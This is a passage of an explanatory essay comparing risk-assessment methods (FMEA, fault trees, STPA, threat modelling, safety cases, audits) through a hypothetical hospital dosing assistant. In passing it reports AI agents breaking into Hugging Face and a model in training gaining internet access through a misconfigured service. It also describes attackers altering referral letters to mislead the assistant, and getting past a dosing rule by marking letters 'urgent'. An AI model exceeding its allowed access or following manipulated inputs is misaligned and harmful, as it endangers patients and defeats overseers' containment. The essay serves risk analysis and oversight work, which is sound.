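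For system failures, the hospital could use *failure mode and effects analysis*. Engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores and deal with the highest results first. An out-of-date drug list might score 6 × 3 × 8 = 144, because staff could go months without noticing it. A lost connection might score 2 × 8 × 1 = 16, because everybody would notice it immediately. The method is thorough, but it considers one part at a time, so it could easily miss an overdose that happens only when an odd letter, a gap in the records and a busy pharmacist coincide.

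A *fault tree* is better for the overdose because it starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Analysts multiply the probabilities of independent causes that must coincide, as with the three conditions above, and add the probabilities of alternative causes if those probabilities are small. If a nurse could also cause the overdose by mistyping a weight, and that happened once in two million questions, the total would be 1.5 in a million. The assumption of independence can be wrong. If the pharmacist checks doses by asking the same assistant, the check may never catch the error. In that case, the probability that the pharmacist misses it rises from 1 in 10 to 1, and the hospital can expect ten overdoses a year instead of one.

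*Threat modelling* suits the theft of the logs. Assessors ask who might want the logs, what for, and how they could get them. The curious employee already has an account, the extortion gang might get in through a software supplier, and the intelligence service might recruit an administrator. Each route needs a different control, but deleting logs after 90 days would reduce the loss in all three cases. Threat modelling is not designed to find the accidental overdose, because it has no adversary.

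*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method from Nancy Leveson, the engineer who argued that accidents can happen without any part failing. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, which here includes the doctor, the assistant, the pharmacist and the infusion pump. For each instruction, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. One dangerous instruction in this hospital would be a recommended dose for a patient nobody there has weighed.

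Leveson and William Young later extended the method to security by including adversaries among the possible causes of a dangerous instruction. An oddly formatted letter and a deliberately altered one can then appear as two causes of the same bad recommendation. A rule that the assistant must not recommend a dose without a weight taken in the hospital deals with both, and analysts can see that it is useful without estimating the chance of an attack. But the method doesn't produce a number for the register, and it depends on analysts thinking of the right dangerous instructions. It also fits theft less naturally, since a thief can copy the logs without changing any instruction.

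### Khlaaf's objection

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that failure mode analysis and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of flaws in its design rather than wear, and it will keep failing under the same conditions until somebody changes the design.

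The difference is clearest with backups. If two pumps fail independently, each in 1 hour out of 1,000, both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours on average. But if the hospital uses a second copy of the assistant to check the first, both copies will usually misread the same letters, so the check will catch very few errors.

Khlaaf thinks machine learning makes the problem worse, because a model's designers determine how it learns but not what it learns. She also considers threat modelling a poor way to find the harm an AI system may do, because threat modelling is meant to protect the system from the outside world.

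Experience with aircraft supports her emphasis on design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that did not cover every hazard. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Yet failure mode analysis is supposed to find this kind of hazard, so the example also shows why analysing parts is still necessary.

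Khlaaf proposes that assessors first describe the conditions in which the system should work, which she calls its *operational design domain*. The term comes from driverless cars, which may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets or in bad weather. For AI systems, she describes these conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the component or interface through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and assets. Assessors go through the combinations and list the hazards they find. They rate each hazard's frequency and severity on a grid she adapted from the US Department of Defense, choose a countermeasure, and rate the hazard again. They repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

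One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent patients with darker skin. No part of the classifier is broken, so a search for broken parts would probably miss the problem. In the hospital, the heading for age might prompt someone to ask whether the assistant can handle doses for newborns.

Being this thorough takes a lot of time. Ten entries under each heading would give 100,000 combinations, and a team that spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which is the hardest part of the hospital's register.

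The best reply to her objection is that a flaw can be permanent while the inputs that trigger it arrive at random. The assistant misreads every letter with the bad layout, but only 1 question in 1,000 involves such a letter. A fault tree can use that frequency just as it would use a pump's failure rate. This works only while the software and the mix of questions stay the same, so it stops working if the developer updates the model, the hospital opens a children's ward, or an attacker starts writing the letters.

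Khlaaf's proposal helps with this, because describing the operational design domain also specifies when the measured frequency applies. She accepts failure mode analysis of components as part of a wider assessment. The hospital therefore has good reason to use both approaches, and to put little trust in a fault tree's numbers where somebody might want to cause the event.

### Assessments in practice

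The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, is a common starting point in the United States. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Qi and colleagues note that the framework treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework recommends learning about safety from fields such as transport and healthcare, and about security from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A hospital that follows this advice might assign accidents to one team and attacks to another, and both teams might fail to notice that the two overdoses in the register come from the same misread letter. The framework covers theft least well of the four categories, because it treats the copying of models and data as only one of several security concerns.

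*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine the leading AI developers. It says audits should cover four areas of risk, and it checks whether existing policies and laws include those areas. For each area, the table adds the closest of the four categories used here.

| Area of risk | Closest category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
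|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Attack by means of AI | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | System failure, accident | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Theft, attack on an AI system | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot | Accident, if any | Partly | No | Partly |

The "fully" rating seems generous in places. The state laws receive it for information security, even though they require developers to report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured.

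The proposed audits provide weak coverage of ordinary system failures. Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except incidents that didn't involve general-purpose AI, such as crashes of Waymo's cars, and incidents that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. It would probably also leave out the 10,000 wrong answers that the hospital's staff catch each year. Brundage and colleagues define information security to cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so their definition would exclude an attack that only shut the assistant down.

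The proposal's main strength is its attention to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which auditors examine one part of a company and draw conclusions about the whole. A model that is safe when auditors test it may become dangerous when somebody relaxes a filter or connects it to a new tool. If the hospital gave the assistant access to referral letters after an audit, the findings would be no use in assessing the risk of the overdoses. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

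*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each type of large-scale risk and that developers show they stay below it. Nuclear regulation works this way, requiring a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For biological weapons made with AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 as an illustration. If that limit is per year, a developer would need about 300,000 years without such an event to prove it from experience alone, so the developer has to argue from how the system works.

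Such an argument is called a *safety case* if it is structured, supported by evidence, and concludes that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital might claim that its assistant will not cause a tenfold overdose because it never recommends a dose without a weight taken in the hospital. As evidence, it might offer a test in which the assistant declined to answer all 10,000 questions that lacked such a weight. That would show with 95 percent confidence that the assistant breaks the rule less than about 3 times in 10,000, but only for questions like those in the test, and an attacker would try different ones.

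OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the documents a developer should have before continuing a run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

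In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it is less certain at that stage that the model will behave as intended. When employees start using the model, OpenAI also watches for data leaks, so the process covers some thefts.

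Ordinary failure is again the risk covered least well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A wrong answer that a nurse catches is not severe, and even a fatal overdose is not a new kind of harm. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

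That focus is reasonable for a developer whose models could contribute to a catastrophe, but it means the hospital has to assess everyday errors itself. Bloomfield and Rushby criticised the same focus in the earlier safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. They thought the commitments concentrated too narrowly on malicious users, and pointed out that AI can also seriously damage society just by being mediocre.

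Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI mostly argue from tests of a finished model. They write that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision the company has already made. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this criticism by requiring the documents before training continues, but the rest still applies if the documents mainly record that nobody has found a problem. On September 20, a model in training got limited access to the internet through a misconfigured network service, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Before then, a safety case could have truthfully reported that nobody knew of the flaw.

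Feakins and colleagues add that engineers have traditionally written safety cases and security cases separately. A hospital that follows this tradition could make a sound argument about accidental overdoses without ever mentioning altered letters.

### When one measure raises another risk

Protective measures can create new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention engineers who add a fire suppression system to protect an aircraft's electronics and then must consider what happens if that system fails. In the hospital's register, a measure against one category of risk often changes the expected loss in another.

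| Measure (all figures illustrative) | System failure | Accident | Malicious attack | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $2 million | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Train the model to resist manipulated letters | $65,000 | $2.6 million | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Keep logs for five years instead of one | $50,000 | $1.6 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Recommend no dose without a weight taken in the hospital | $250,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |

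Developers can make a model more resistant to manipulation by training it on manipulated inputs, but Qi and colleagues report that this tends to make it less accurate on ordinary ones. The table assumes that errors of both kinds rise by 30 percent and that an attack's chance of success falls from 40 to 10 percent. The hospital then gains $750,000 from fewer successful attacks and loses $615,000 from extra mistakes, so the training seems worthwhile. But nobody can measure the chance of an attempt, and if it is 2 percent instead of 5, the gain from fewer successful attacks is only $300,000, which is less than the loss from extra mistakes.

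Longer logs help staff trace errors to their causes, which is why the table shows fewer accidents, but they also give a thief more to take. Audits have a similar trade-off. Auditors who can inspect a developer's models and internal records may find dangerous faults, but each person with access is another route for a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

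The table leaves out one cost of the rule about weights, which looks like the best measure listed. It counts only the cost of weighing patients, which is $20 of a nurse's time for each of the 10,000 questions a year that concern a patient without a recorded weight. But some emergency patients cannot be weighed, and waiting for a dose could kill them. Two such deaths a year, at $2 million each, would cost more than the rule saves. The obvious solution is an exception for emergencies, but an intruder could then get around the rule by marking the altered letters "urgent".
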